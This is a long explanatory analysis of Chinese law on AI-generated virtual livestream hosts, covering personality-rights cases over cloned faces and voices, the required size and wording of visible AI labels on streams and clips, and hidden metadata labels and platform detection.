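On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court (2026) issued *关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见*, a 24-article Opinion on how courts should decide disputes involving AI. It does not create new law. Zhao, in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes*, describes it as a judicial policy document, which ranks below legislation and formal judicial interpretation but carries considerable authority in practice.

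Article 4 covers AI clones of real people. A person can sue if someone uses AI to process her name or likeness without consent, generates a virtual figure that others can recognise as her, and then uses or publishes it. She can also sue if someone uses her speech as training material without consent and generates a synthetic voice that imitates her timbre, intonation and pronunciation style closely enough to identify her. These are the three features from the 2024 judgment. Only the rule on faces mentions use or publication, so an employer that kept generating speech in a former employee's voice for internal tests might already infringe her rights.

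The Beijing lawyer Wu Xiaolin summed up the standard as "identifiable equals infringement" (Chen, 2026, *China's top court sets rules for AI deepfakes*). This is a useful warning, but it omits consent, which makes an identifiable copy lawful, and fault, which a claimant must normally prove to recover damages. Under Article 3 of the Opinion, judges should apply ordinary fault liability unless a statute provides otherwise. In judging fault, they should consider how autonomous and transparent the system was, what the parties did to prevent harm, and how far the user could foresee and control it.

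Under the Personal Information Protection Law, a company that harms someone by mishandling her personal information must pay damages unless it can prove that it was not at fault. An employee whose face or voice has been cloned therefore has reason to sue under this law as well, since doing so moves part of the burden of proof to the company.

The recognisability test is easy to apply to an exact clone but much harder with a blended one. A vendor could mix the faces of three employees, or shift the pitch of a voice until colleagues disagreed about whose it was. Chen reports that blended faces and subtly altered voices already make infringement hard to establish in short online dramas. In *论人工智能时代肖像可识别性的判断标准*, published eight months before the Opinion, the law professor 阮 (2026) criticises the usual method, in which a judge weighs all the circumstances together. 阮 argues that it leaves too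 much to the judge's discretion and ignores the different interests that a likeness protects (dignity, identity and property), which may each need their own threshold. The Opinion does not adopt separate thresholds for these interests.

A celebrity's face has a market value because millions recognise it, while only friends, customers and colleagues may recognise a snack company's employee. She would have almost no protection if judges asked whether the whole public knew her. Under the 2024 judgment, the test is whether listeners can connect the copy with the person, and comparing the two can settle that even if she is unknown.

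If generated content infringes someone's personality rights, Article 7 of the Opinion also lets that person send the provider their identity details and preliminary evidence. If the provider then fails to act in time, it is liable for the harm. Xinhua's *China's top court sets rules for AI deepfakes and other disputes* (2026) explains that the person can also ask a court for an injunction in urgent cases where delay could cause harm that is difficult to repair.

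### Merchants that do not check

Ten days after the Opinion, 中国之声 (2026), in *警惕！“仿冒名人带货”构成侵权 最高法给出判例*, reported a model case from the same court that shows how the court assesses a seller's fault. In 2024, a media company in Xuzhou hired an online promoter to advertise its parenting books. The promoter's videos combined clips of a well-known education scholar's lectures with an AI voice very close to hers and linked to the company's shop, all without her consent.

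The Beijing Internet Court held that the videos infringed her rights in her likeness and voice. The company had not made the videos, but the court found it negligent for not checking where they came from or whether she had authorised them. In July 2025 the court ordered the company to apologise and pay 120,000 yuan of the 250,000 she had claimed. The Supreme People's Court drew the general rule that a merchant is jointly liable with its promoter if it negligently fails to review the promoter's material.

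The promoter made recorded videos rather than using a live virtual host, but the reasoning applies equally to a merchant that rents a face from a vendor's catalogue. The Xuzhou company had to pay because it ignored its duty to check, whereas the unknowing buyers in the 2024 case paid nothing. A merchant should therefore ask for the signed authorisation of the person behind a catalogue face, and 黄 recommends attaching it to the main contract.

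### Employees who leave

The reported case closest to that of a cloned host who resigns comes from Hangzhou, the snack company's city. 骆 (2026) reported in *离职员工的声音被AI化用于虚拟角色配音* that a worker surnamed Zhou joined a media company in April 2022 as a "virtual artist", whose duties included livestreaming and making videos. An annex to the employment contract gave the company the intellectual property and other property rights in work from that period. In August 2023 the company asked Zhou to record material for a voice and AI training project, saying it urgently needed the recordings for internal tests. Zhou asked about a contract and a fee, but the company gave no clear answer.

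Zhou left in September 2024 and soon found that the company was using an AI version of the voice for a virtual character in livestreams, shopping-centre displays and items on the games store Steam. The company replied that it owned the copyright in the recordings. The Binjiang District Court rejected this defence, holding that a clause about intellectual property does not transfer personality rights. Following Article 1023 of the Civil Code, the court also considered whether the public could still recognise Zhou after the AI processing, and found that they could, as 粟 (2026) reported in *离职员工被前公司AI“偷声”合法使用还是人格权侵权？*. The earlier discussion of a fee counted against the company because it showed that the company knew it needed separate permission.

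The court ordered the company to stop, apologise in writing and pay 20,000 yuan, a fifth of what Zhou had claimed. Neither side appealed. The case concerned a voice and a fictional character, so the court did not have to rule on cloned faces, but Article 4 of the Opinion now gives a recognisable face the same protection. The award is small enough that a company comparing it only with the cost of a human host might take the risk. The order to stop is more serious for a business whose host is on air all day.

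吴 (2026), in *公司未经同意用离职员工肖像打广告？法院判了*, described a Shenzhen case about an employee's face in ordinary video. She had appeared in a product advertisement and left the company in June 2023, but it kept using the video for nearly a year and a half. The Longgang District Court inferred that she had agreed to its use while she worked there, since she knew its purpose. It held that without an agreed term the permission lasted only as long as the job. The company had to post an apology on its shop's home page for at least 30 days and pay damages. Its sole shareholder was jointly liable because it could not show that its assets were separate from the company's.

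Similar disputes are likely to follow. Caixin Global's *When Employees Leave, Their AI Clones Carry On Working* (2026) describes a video editor who found her cloned voice in company advertisements after she resigned. It also describes companies that train "digital employees" on their workers' decisions and personality traits. Some workers have responded with open-source tools that make their data harder to collect.

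### What the licence should contain

In both the Zhou and Longgang cases, the deciding issue was what the employer had failed to put in writing. An employment contract, intellectual property clause or advertising agreement does not implicitly authorise a clone, and 黄 gives the same warning about celebrities with existing endorsement deals. Even if an agency represents the person, the brand needs separate consent from the person herself.

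A usable licence lists the face, the voice and any stage name separately, and limits the host to particular products, channels and regions. It should also state whether the company may retrain the model on the same recordings or generate new kinds of content. If the snack company's employee agreed to sell biscuits on one platform, her clone should not appear in a film about weight-loss tea. Vague wording usually hurts the company, because Article 1021 of the Civil Code requires courts to interpret unclear terms on the use of a likeness in the person's favour.

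The length of the licence is harder to settle. If the licence has no clear term, Article 1022 lets either side end it after reasonable notice. If it has a fixed term, the person whose likeness it covers can end it early only for a proper reason, and may have to compensate the company for its loss. But the Personal Information Protection Law lets that person withdraw consent to the use of their face and voice data at any time, without giving a reason. 黄 thinks this tension deserves the most attention in practice, and advises companies to agree in advance what withdrawal will mean for the host, the data and old recordings. Such a clause can make withdrawal orderly, but it cannot lawfully remove the right to withdraw.

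### When the snack company's employee resigns

Suppose the employee gives a month's notice, and the company has only her employment contract and a general form agreeing to "promotional use" of her image. The company should plan to take the host off air by her last day. On the Longgang court's reasoning, any permission she gave ends with the job, and the form may never have counted as separate consent to cloning. If it didn't, the broadcasts made while she was employed are open to challenge too.

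Clips on the company's product pages keep showing her face after the livestream stops, and the Longgang employer lost its case over leftover recordings like these. The company should remove the clips and tell the vendor in writing to disable her digital figure and delete her footage and voice samples. She could also write to the vendor herself, and the vendor would risk liability if it ignored her.

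The rules for the trained model are less clear. When a person withdraws consent, the Personal Information Protection Law requires that her data be deleted or, if deletion is technically too difficult, that all processing except storage and protection stop. It does not specify whether the numerical parameters of a model that can reproduce her voice count as her data, so 黄 wants the contract to cover model parameters explicitly. If the vendor built a small separate model for her voice, it can delete that model. If it also used her recordings to improve the engine that serves all its customers, deletion could mean retraining the engine, which the vendor would resist.

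The snack company may own a copyright in the host it paid to have designed. In 2023 the Hangzhou Internet Court protected the technology company Mofa's copyright in a digital human called Ada after another business posted videos of the figure without permission, according to China Justice Observer's *China Renders Its First Court Judgement on Digital Human Infringement*. A copyright like this would let the snack company stop a competitor from copying its host, but it would not let the company keep showing a former employee's face, for the same reason that copyright in recordings did not protect Zhou's employer.

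If the employee had separately agreed to a two-year licence that expressly continued after she left the company, the virtual host could stay on air unless she withdrew her consent. The company could offer her a continuing fee to encourage her not to withdraw it. If she wanted no further involvement, the company could copy another employee's face and voice after notifying that employee and getting her consent.

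The resignation does not affect the vendor's filing numbers, which belong to the algorithms. The vendor can normally give the same software a new face without filing again. The numbers would have stayed on the vendor's website even if the company had illegally kept the old face on air.

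## Labelling the host on screen

Viewers must be able to tell that a host on air is synthetic. The rules achieve this mainly through a visible label, a notice that people can see or hear, unlike the hidden label in a file's data. Four instruments in force govern visible labels, and the Draft Digital Human Measures would add a fifth. They overlap and place the duty on different parties.

| Instrument | Who must act | When | What the visible label needs |
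|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Synthesis Provisions, Article 17 | Service provider | The service could confuse the public | Conspicuous marking in a reasonable position and area |
| Labelling Measures, Articles 4 and 10 | Service provider; the user must also declare AI content on publishing it | Same test for the provider; any AI-generated content for the user | For video, a conspicuous notice on the opening frame and around the player |
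| Labelling Standard | Service provider and platform | Whenever they label AI content | Set wording, minimum text height, position and duration |
| Livestream Measures, Article 37 | Room operator | An AI-generated figure sells in a livestream | A notice that continues throughout |
| Draft Digital Human Measures, Article 13 | Provider, user and platform | Any digital virtual human is on display | The words "digital human" (数字人) on screen throughout |

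### From a principle to a measurement

Article 17 of the Deep Synthesis Provisions lists services that must be conspicuously labelled if they could confuse the public. The snack company's host uses three of them, namely dialogue that simulates a person, an imitated voice and a generated face. The vendor, as the provider, therefore has to label it. The article does not specify the label's wording, size or duration. *给人工智能生成合成内容贴上数字标识* (2025), an expert commentary on the news site 环球网, describes the 2025 rules as a more detailed and technical version of this 2022 principle.

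The CAC and three other departments issued the Labelling Measures, *人工智能生成合成内容标识办法*, in March 2025. Article 4 sets out where the notice goes for each type of content. Text needs a notice at the beginning, the end or a suitable point in the middle, or a conspicuous notice beside the text or in the interface. Audio needs a spoken notice or a rhythm signal at one of those points, or a notice in the interface. Video needs a conspicuous notice on the opening frame and in a suitable place around the player, while notices in the middle and at the end are optional. If a service lets customers download or export what it generates, the file must also contain a visible label.

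One virtual host can need several of these labels. If the snack company's language model also posts answers in the comments, those answers are AI-generated text and need their own label. A small "AI" mark beside each reply is enough under the Labelling Standard.

The Standard, *人工智能生成合成内容标识方法* (GB 45438-2025), supplies the measurements. Clause 5.4 covers video:

- **Wording.** The label must be text. It must contain "人工智能" (artificial intelligence) or "AI", and also "生成" (generated), "合成" (synthesised) or both.
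- **Position.** It must be on the opening frame, at an edge or corner of the picture.
- **Size.** The text height "不应低于画面最短边长度的5%", meaning that it must not fall below 5 percent of the length of the frame's shortest side.
- **Duration.** The label must stay up for at least two seconds at normal playback speed.

In Chinese standards, the verb 应 marks a requirement. Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling*, an English version with commentary, translates it as "should" in these clauses, which makes them look like advice.

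The wording rule excludes several labels that a marketing department might choose. "虚拟主播" (virtual host) contains neither required element, and "AI主播" (AI host) contains only the first. "AI生成" (AI-generated), one of the Standard's own examples, contains both in four characters.

Under a separate clause of the Standard, an audio label may be either a sentence spoken at normal speed, defined as roughly 120 to 160 characters a minute, or the rhythm short-long, short-short, which is Morse code for "AI". Few shoppers will recognise the Morse code, so a company that wants listeners to understand the label would do better to use speech.

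### Output without a label

Under Article 9 of the Labelling Measures, a provider may supply content with no visible label if a customer asks for it and the user agreement has made clear that the customer is responsible for labelling the content and for how it is used. The provider must also keep logs, including who received the content, for at least six months.

This exception changes who adds the label, but viewers should still see one. In the Q&A published with the Measures, the CAC says the customer must declare the content as AI-generated and add a visible label before releasing it to the public. Article 10 also requires anyone who publishes AI-generated content on a platform to use the platform's labelling function.

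The snack company has a practical reason to use Article 9. If the vendor builds a label into the lower corner of the picture, the platform's app may cover it with a product card. With an unlabelled feed, the company can put the label where its layout leaves room, but it then becomes the one that must explain a missing label.

### Why a livestream needed its own rule

The video clause suits a file that every viewer starts from the beginning. The snack company's broadcast runs around the clock, so its opening frame appears once and nearly everyone joins after it. A two-second label at the start would be on screen for 0.002 percent of the first day.

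Repeating the label occasionally would not help much. Judging by JD.com's festival figures, viewers stay with an ordinary digital host for about 40 seconds. If the company showed a two-second label every ten minutes, such a viewer would have about a 7 percent chance of seeing any part of it.

The first paragraph of Article 37 of the Livestream Measures requires a room operator that sells with an AI-generated figure to follow the relevant laws and mandatory national standards, label the figure as national rules require, and continuously remind consumers that AI or similar technology generated it. The Labelling Standard itself covers only companies that offer generation services or distribute content. The snack company does neither, but Article 37 makes it follow the Standard while it is selling live.

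Article 37 also applies whether or not the public could be confused. The vendor of an obviously drawn cartoon girl could argue under Article 17 of the Deep Synthesis Provisions that nobody would mistake her for a person, though her cloned voice weakens the argument. If AI generated her, the room operator cannot use that argument to avoid the duty to keep reminding viewers.

What "continuously" (持续) requires is less certain. Article 26 of the same Measures requires the operator to display the seller's name and address continuously, whereas Article 37 uses the verb for reminding or prompting (提示). This difference gives a company only a weak argument that a spoken reminder every few minutes is enough, because most viewers would miss the reminder for the reason just given, and the national rules that Article 37 incorporates call for a visible notice. In an interview with the local news site,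 *直播带货新规 深圳市场监管权威解读《直播电商监督管理办法》* (2026), Shenzhen's market regulator says that an AI host must carry a label and that consumers must be told continuously that AI generated the content.

A spoken reminder is still a useful addition, because some viewers listen while doing something else and others cannot see the screen. The ten-character sentence "本直播由人工智能生成" ("AI generated this livestream") takes four to five seconds to say at the Standard's normal speaking rate.

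The Labelling Standard has no clause on livestreams. Its video clause sets a text height but requires the label for only two seconds at the start. Clause 5.6, on interactive interfaces, requires text that stays on display near the content or at the top, bottom or background of the screen, but sets no minimum height. A sales livestream in which viewers question a generated host falls under both clauses. The safest course is to keep a label on screen throughout the stream, at the text height required for video.

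### The label on a 1080 by 1920 stream

The snack company broadcasts in portrait format, 1080 pixels wide and 1920 high. The label's text must be at least 54 pixels high, which is 5 percent of the shortest side. On a phone screen 7 centimetres wide that shows the full width of the picture, this is about 3.5 millimetres.

The company should set the text somewhat larger, at about 60 pixels, because the Standard does not specify whether to measure the character itself or the box that the font reserves for it. A Chinese character usually fills a little less than its box, so a font set at exactly 54 pixels could produce characters a few pixels too short.

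Chinese characters are about as wide as they are high, so at 60 pixels high, "AI生成" is about 180 pixels wide, a sixth of the frame. The Standard's longer example, "人工智能生成合成" (generated and synthesised by artificial intelligence), is about 480 pixels wide, close to half the frame, and much harder to fit beside a face.

The Standard allows the label at any edge or corner, but the app places its own controls over the picture. Layouts differ between platforms and change with updates. If the account name and viewer count cover the top 250 pixels, and comments, the product card and the buttons cover the bottom 650, all four corners are covered and a band 1,020 pixels high remains in the middle. The best place for the label is then the left edge just below the account name, with the text between about 270 and 330 pixels from the top.

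The label also needs a side margin, because many phone screens are proportionally narrower than the stream (9:20 instead of 9:16). If the app enlarges the picture to fill such a screen, it cuts 108 pixels from each side of the 1,080-pixel-wide picture. A label that starts 20 pixels from the left edge would lose its first letters, so the label should start about 120 pixels in.

Starting there, "AI生成" would end about 300 pixels from the left, leaving most of the width for the host's face. The company should put the text on a plain dark or light panel, because the background may change when the host moves or a new product appears. It should then check the label on several real phones, with a product card open and comments running, and again whenever the app changes its layout.

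Viewers on slow connections may receive a smaller version of the stream, which does not affect compliance because the label shrinks with the frame. In a 540 by 960 version, a 54-pixel label shrinks to 27 pixels, the minimum for that size.

The platform's own AI notice avoids the cropping problem, because the app draws it over the picture at a fixed place on the screen. Article 10 of the Labelling Measures requires the company to switch it on anyway. But relying on it alone would be risky, because the company does not control its size or wording, and it disappears when someone saves the video.

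### When the stream becomes clips

Merchants often cut a long broadcast into short videos and post them. Each clip is a new video with its own opening frame, so a label shown only at the start of the broadcast will be missing from almost every clip. A label built into the picture throughout the stream appears in each clip unless the editor crops or covers it.

What editing does to the label depends on the method. The table assumes a 54-pixel label, the legal minimum for the original stream.

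| What the editor does | Finished frame | Minimum height | Label height in the clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the whole frame | 1080 × 1920 | 54 | 54 |
| Reduces the whole frame | 720 × 1280 | 36 | 36 |
| Shrinks the stream to half size inside a frame with captions | 1080 × 1920 | 54 | 27, too small |
| Cuts a landscape strip from the middle and enlarges it | 1920 × 1080 | 54 | 96 if the strip includes the label, otherwise none |

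Reducing the whole frame is always safe because the required label size is a proportion of the frame. The half-size layout, popular because it leaves space for large captions, fails unless the editor adds a new label. A landscape strip cut from the centre of the picture is only about 608 pixels high before enlargement and starts about 656 pixels from the top, so it would miss a label placed 270 pixels down. The simplest precaution is a template that puts a new 60-pixel label on the edge of every clip for its full length.

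The two-second minimum applies to the finished clip. A label that lasted two seconds in the original may be too short if an editor speeds up the footage. A viewer watching at double speed does not cause a breach, since the Standard counts time at normal playback speed.

Platforms may demand more than the law does. One short-video platform began enforcing a code on AI in sales clips in August 2026, according to *AI带货须亮明“身份”* (中工网, 2026). Creators must add an AI label when they post a sales clip, even if AI only assisted, and the generated content must match the real product. The platform limits the distribution of unlabelled clips, which may do more harm than a small fine to a merchant that depends on being seen.

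### Clips as advertisements

Clips that promote goods usually count as advertisements, so they are subject to a different notice requirement and a less strict rule on AI. SAMR's *互联网广告可识别性执法指南* (2024) guides market regulators on when consumers can recognise an internet advertisement as one. An advertisement that appears among news or entertainment content needs the word "广告" (advertisement). A seller's post on its own account can be recognisable without the word if the account name identifies the seller. So can a livestream that makes clear throughout that the room belongs to the merchant.

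For advertisements made with AI, the guideline only encourages publishers to add a notice such as "本广告由AI技术生成" ("AI technology generated this advertisement"). The guideline dates from August 2024, a year before the Labelling Measures took effect, but people still cite it. In November 2026, *“方桃子”被罚，企业运营AI虚拟人广告的边界在哪？* (耿, 2026), an article on advertising with virtual humans, described the notice as encouraged.

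Under the Labelling Measures, the snack company must declare an AI-generated clip when it publishes it. The advertising guideline does not displace this requirement, although reading it alone could suggest that AI labels are optional. Nor can the company use "广告", which identifies a sales message, in place of "AI生成", which identifies a synthetic picture. A promoted clip of the company's host may well need both labels.

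### Does "conspicuous" have a standard?

In September 2026 the newspaper Legal Daily interviewed lawyers about videos that used AI-generated newsreaders to sell health products, mainly to older people (法治日报, 2026, *细化“显著标识”标准 完善全链条前端防护*). Wang Jun, the chief partner of a Beijing law firm, argued that the rules require a conspicuous AI label but set no firm numerical standard for the size or position of its text. Wang said sellers therefore put small text in a corner to appear compliant.

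The article was about recorded video, and clause 5.4 of the Standard contradicts its complaint on that subject. The clause sets both the size and the position of the label, and the Standard had already been in force for more than a year. An inspector can check the size by measuring the height of the characters in a frame and dividing it by the frame's shortest side. A 20-pixel label on a frame whose shortest side is 1080 pixels comes to 1.9 percent, well below the 5 percent minimum.

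The inspector should measure the original file, not a phone screenshot. A 45-pixel label is only 4.2 percent of the full frame, but if the app crops the sides, the label takes up 5.2 percent of the visible width and appears to pass.

In August 2023 China's information security standards committee published a draft guide that accepted a label if its text was 20 pixels high or if it covered 0.3 percent of the screen, according to Akin Gump's *Technical Committee Issues Practical Guide to Cybersecurity Standards* (2023). Text with a fixed pixel height becomes harder to read as screens become sharper. The 2025 Standard sets the minimum height as a proportion instead, which makes it 2.7 times as high on the snack company's stream.

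Li Dawei, another lawyer whom Legal Daily interviewed, called shrinking an "AI合成" notice to tiny corner text a typical breach. His account is closer to the Standard than Wang's. Such a label is unlawful because its text is not tall enough. Its position and wording comply, since the Standard requires the label to be at an edge or corner and "AI合成" contains both required elements.

Wang's complaint is stronger outside that clause. The Standard gives no size for labels in interactive interfaces, so a company that treated its sales room purely as an interface could defend much smaller text. The Labelling Measures also require platforms to add conspicuous notices around content that they identify as AI-generated, and those notices have no required size either.

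Even the video clause leaves much to judgement. It requires a legible font but, unlike the clauses on text and interfaces, does not mention colour. Pale grey characters 54 pixels high could be almost invisible against a white kitchen wall. The general definition of a visible label requires that users can perceive it clearly, but an official still has to decide whether they can. The clause also measures the label against the frame, not against other things on screen, so a 54-pixel label beside a flashing price 200 pixels high meets the size requirement but may still go unnoticed. The Standard does not define how far an "edge" extends from the border, which matters to a company that moves its label inwards to avoid cropping.

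It is also unclear whether users must follow the Standard's figures. The vendor must follow them when it exports a file, and the room operator must follow them during a livestream. But the snack company could obtain unlabelled video under Article 9, edit a clip and add its own 20-pixel notice. The Standard is addressed to service providers, and Article 10 requires the user to declare the content and use the platform's labelling function. An official could reasonably argue that the CAC expects the user's label to meet the Standard, but this is not explicit in the text, and a merchant could contest it.

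Regulators could settle most of this with a short amendment. It would extend the 5 percent minimum to interfaces and to users who add their own labels, and set a minimum contrast between the text and its background. Web designers already measure contrast as a ratio, so the contrast rule would not need a new technique. The effect of surrounding clutter is harder to measure, and inspectors would probably still have to judge it.

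### Performers and the "digital human" label

If a hidden performer drives the host, the right wording depends on how the company makes the picture. "AI生成" is correct when a model generates the face, since the Standard's appendix of typical cases includes services that manipulate faces and postures. Graphics made without AI fall outside the Standard's definition, and for these the company could use an accurate notice such as "虚拟形象，真人驱动" ("virtual figure, driven by a real person").

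An AI label on a performer's figure can be accurate but still mislead viewers if a person is reading the comments and choosing the replies. None of these labelling provisions requires the company to disclose that person's role. Viewers who tell what they think is a machine about their health might have been more careful if they had known a person was reading, so a company that uses both human-operated and automated hosts would do well to disclose which one is on air.

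The draft's "digital human" notice would suit either kind of host. 黄 explains that it would have to contain the words "数字人" and appear in the same area of the screen as the figure. 黄 considers the notice especially important in retail, where companies try to increase sales by making their figures as lifelike and trustworthy as they can, which also makes viewers more likely to mistake them for people.

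The new notice would not replace the existing one, because the draft also requires compliance with the rules on labelling AI content. "数字人" (digital human) alone contains neither of the Standard's required elements. "AI生成数字人" (AI-generated digital human) would satisfy the wording of both the draft and the Standard. With characters 60 pixels high, it would be about 360 pixels wide, so the snack company might need to move its host a little to the right or split the notice over two lines.

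The draft gives no text height for its notice. It places the notice in the host's display area, while the Standard places its notice at the edge of the frame. These positions could conflict if the host appears as a small figure in the middle of the screen. The company would then need two notices, or a layout that puts the host against an edge.

The provider, the user and the platform would share the duty to label the host, so all three could add a notice and crowd the screen, or each could assume that another had done it. The labelling term in the vendor's contract should therefore name one party to place the label in the picture and another to check it on air. The snack company should not remove its own label just because the platform has added one.

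## Hidden labels and how platforms detect synthetic video

A hidden label lets a platform's software recognise a synthetic clip at upload, before anyone has watched it. The label is in the file's metadata, the descriptive data stored with its pictures and sound. A phone photograph's metadata, for example, usually include the date and camera settings. Metadata do not show on screen, but ordinary software can read them.

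Article 5 of the Labelling Measures requires companies that generate content for the public to put a hidden label in the metadata of their files. This duty is wider than the one on visible labels, because it applies even if nobody could mistake the content for real. The Article 9 exception for customers who want unlabelled video does not cover the hidden label. The snack company's vendor therefore has to write a hidden label into every clip it exports.

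### What the hidden label records

Under the Labelling Standard, the vendor adds a metadata field that has "AIGC" (AI-generated content) in its name and holds seven entries.

| Entry | What it records | Who writes it |
|---|---|---|
| Label | Whether the content is (1), may be (2) or is suspected to be (3) AI-generated | Vendor, or the platform if the file arrives without a label |
| ContentProducer | Name or code of the company that generated the content | Vendor |
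| ProduceID | That company's unique number for the content | Vendor |
| ReservedCode1 | Optional security data | Vendor |
| ContentPropagator | Name or code of the company that distributes the content | Vendor at first, then the platform |
| PropagateID | The distributor's unique number for the content | Vendor at first, then the platform |
| ReservedCode2 | Optional security data | Platform |

Suppose the vendor exports a clip of the host presenting peanut biscuits. With invented codes, the record would read:

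```
{"AIGC":{"Label":"1","ContentProducer":"VENDOR-HZ-01","ProduceID":"CLIP-000417","ReservedCode1":"","ContentPropagator":"VENDOR-HZ-01","PropagateID":"CLIP-000417","ReservedCode2":""}}
```

The vendor's details appear twice because the Standard requires the distributor's entries to match the producer's when the vendor first writes the label. Once the snack company posts the clip, the platform enters its own code and number, such as "PLATFORM-A" and "V-9920315". The example uses Latin letters because the Standard limits the entries mainly to basic letters, digits and punctuation, which excludes company names in Chinese characters. According to Geopolitechs, the authorities issued coding rules for service providers at the same time as the Measures.

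The record does not name the snack company. To find out who ordered the clip, an official would have to ask the vendor about CLIP-000417 or ask the platform which account posted V-9920315. The record also has room for only one distributor, and the Standard allows only one hidden label of this kind per file. If a viewer saved the clip and posted it on another platform, that platform would presumably overwrite the first platform's entries. The record would then show where the clip began and where it last appeared, but nothing in between.

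A forger could copy a genuine record into a different file, and the reserved entries exist partly to prevent this. TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, issued six practice guides on labelling and detection in August 2025, according to MLex's *China's issues guidelines on labeling, detecting AI-generated content* (2025). Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 adopted Guidelines on Cybersecurity Protection for AI-Generated Synthetic Content Identification Metadata* describes the one that covers security. A digital signature lets others check who wrote the record. A hash, a short string computed from the clip, ties the record to that clip because a different clip would produce a different string. Companies may leave both reserved entries empty.

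The Measures encourage but do not require digital watermarks, which are patterns in the picture or sound too slight for people to notice. The CAC explains in its published Q&A that adding watermarks to multimedia files is still technically difficult or may raise companies' costs. The compulsory label is therefore the cheaper kind, but files also lose it more easily, according to the tests described below.

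### How a platform decides which notice to show

Article 6 of the Measures requires platforms to check each uploaded file for a hidden label. If there is none, the platform relies on the uploader's declaration or, failing that, on its own detection software.

| What the platform finds | Notice beside the content | Label entry |
|---|---|---|
| A hidden label marking the content as AI-generated | The content is AI-generated | 1 |
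| No hidden label, but the uploader declares AI use | The content may be AI-generated | 2 |
| Neither, but a visible label or other traces of AI generation | The content is suspected to be AI-generated | 3 |
| None of these | None | None |

The peanut biscuit clip could receive any of these notices. If the vendor's record is intact, the platform tells viewers that the clip is AI-generated. If the record is missing but a marketing employee declares AI use, the platform tells them only that the clip may be AI-generated. If she forgets, the platform's software may still recognise the words "AI生成" in the corner of the picture, which count as a trace, and the platform then labels the clip "suspected".

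Whenever a platform shows one of the three notices, it must also write the content's AI status, the platform's own name or code, and its own number into the metadata. A clip that arrived without a hidden label should therefore gain one. The Standard does not specify what the platform should enter for a producer it cannot identify.

The notice for declared content is oddly weakly worded, since uploaders who declare AI use normally know that they used it. The caution is partly justified because the platform cannot verify the declaration, and somebody might wrongly declare a genuine video to be synthetic. But the snack company's viewers would learn less from the notice than the company had admitted, which is another reason for the company to keep its own label in the picture.

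The Measures also leave a gap for files that have already been on another platform. A clip might arrive with the metadata entry 2 or 3, meaning it is possibly or suspected to be AI-generated. Article 6 reserves the firmest notice for content that the metadata clearly mark as AI-generated. It would be sensible for the new platform to repeat the earlier doubt in its own notice, but no article requires this.

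Platform notices do not always follow the three levels. Among the AI newsreader videos that Legal Daily investigated, a few had no label from the seller, only a platform notice that the clip "may" use AI generation technology. If those sellers had declared nothing, the notice should have said "suspected" under Article 6, or made a definite statement if the platform had found a hidden label. In that case, few shoppers would notice the difference, but an official who relied on the wording would wrongly conclude that the seller had declared AI use.

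### What uploaders and app stores must do

Article 10 requires uploaders to declare AI-generated content. It also forbids anyone to maliciously delete, alter, forge or hide a label, or to supply tools or services for doing so. Its ban on harming others through improper labelling would cover a competitor who marked a human seller's genuine video as synthetic. The word "maliciously" probably protects an employee who accidentally removes a hidden label, but she still has to declare the clip as AI-generated.

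Article 7 requires app stores to ask whether a new app offers AI generation and, if so, to examine the developer's labelling documents. 解 and colleagues reduce this to two questions for the review form, whether the app generates content and whether its labelling is complete. In September 2026 the CAC reported in *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* that the stores run by Huawei, Xiaomi, OPPO and vivo were also retesting samples of apps already on sale.

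This check misses browser-based tools such as Wondershare's virtual-host software, whose manual recommends Chrome. Article 12 partly closes the gap by requiring providers to submit labelling documents to the authorities when they file an algorithm or undergo a security assessment, even if no app store has reviewed the tool.

### Why a livestream does not fit the scheme

The Measures define metadata as descriptive information in the header of a file. A clip has a header, but the snack company's live broadcast is a continuous signal. The vendor's software generates pictures and sound, an encoder compresses them, and the platform usually compresses the signal again into several versions for different connection speeds. Data that the vendor attached at the start may not survive this processing, and a shopper who joins later would not normally receive it anyway.

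Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 adopted Guidelines on Identification Methods for AI-Generated Synthetic Video Content* describes TC260's video guide as giving methods for labelling files in formats such as MP4, MOV and FLV. Streaming services also use FLV for live video, but the guide does not extend the labelling duty to continuous live streams.

The platform will therefore seldom find a hidden label in a live room and must rely on declaration or detection. Under a literal reading of Article 6, it would then show a notice that the host "may be" or "is suspected to be" synthetic, alongside the room operator's own label under Article 37 of the Livestream Measures stating that the host is synthetic.

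The scheme works again once someone saves the broadcast as a file. But a clip that the snack company cuts from a recording may never have had a hidden label, because the vendor never exported it. In that case, the platform depends on the company's declaration.

### What platforms and vendors use instead

The simplest substitute is for the seller to declare the use of AI when opening the room. Wondershare's manual, which covers Douyin, Kuaishou and other platforms, lists adding an AI label as a step in setting up a room, along with decorating it and generating a script. When the Deep Synthesis Provisions were still new, Douyin introduced its own rule requiring creators to label AI content, according to the South China Morning Post's *TikTok's Chinese sibling Douyin asks creators on the platform to label content*. Declarations are easy to make, but they depend on the seller's honesty.

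Platforms also match faces and voices. The CAC's September notice lists ten platforms, including Douyin, Kuaishou and Taobao, that had improved their recognition models, launched real-time face-checking systems, and enlarged their libraries of faces, voiceprints and past violations. The notice gives no accuracy figures.

Matching helps mainly against impersonation. If a stream shows a famous doctor's face on an account that has nothing to do with her, the platform has good reason to investigate. The match does not prove that the face is synthetic, because the real doctor would match too. Matching also does little to find an unlabelled host copied from an unknown person, such as the snack company's employee, whose face is unlikely to be in any library.

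Watermarks suit live video better in principle, because the vendor can put the pattern into every frame and the platform can check for it at any moment. But not all existing tools work this way. The tool described in Alibaba Cloud's *Add identifiers to AIGC videos* takes a file name and a download address as input, which a broadcast in progress doesn't have.

Beijing's police have proposed a stricter rule in a draft local standard for virtual humans, *信息安全 虚拟数字人安全技术要求* (2026). The draft requires a virtual human's output to carry hidden labels that software can still read after compression, cropping and added noise. This addresses the weakness directly, because live video is compressed and often cropped on its way to a phone. But the draft does not state how much compression the label must withstand or how often software must read it successfully, so a vendor could pass an easy test of its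 own design.

*Trustworthy Authentication Mechanism for Video Coding at an Elementary Stream Level* (Pfaff, Sühring and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for signing the compressed video data itself instead of the file around it. The method comes from JVET, an international group that develops video-coding standards, and could work for a live signal. A signature shows who sent the video and whether anyone has changed it since, but not whether AI made it. A platform that compressed the signal again would have to sign its own version, since the sender's signature would no longer match.

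### Detecting a host without a label

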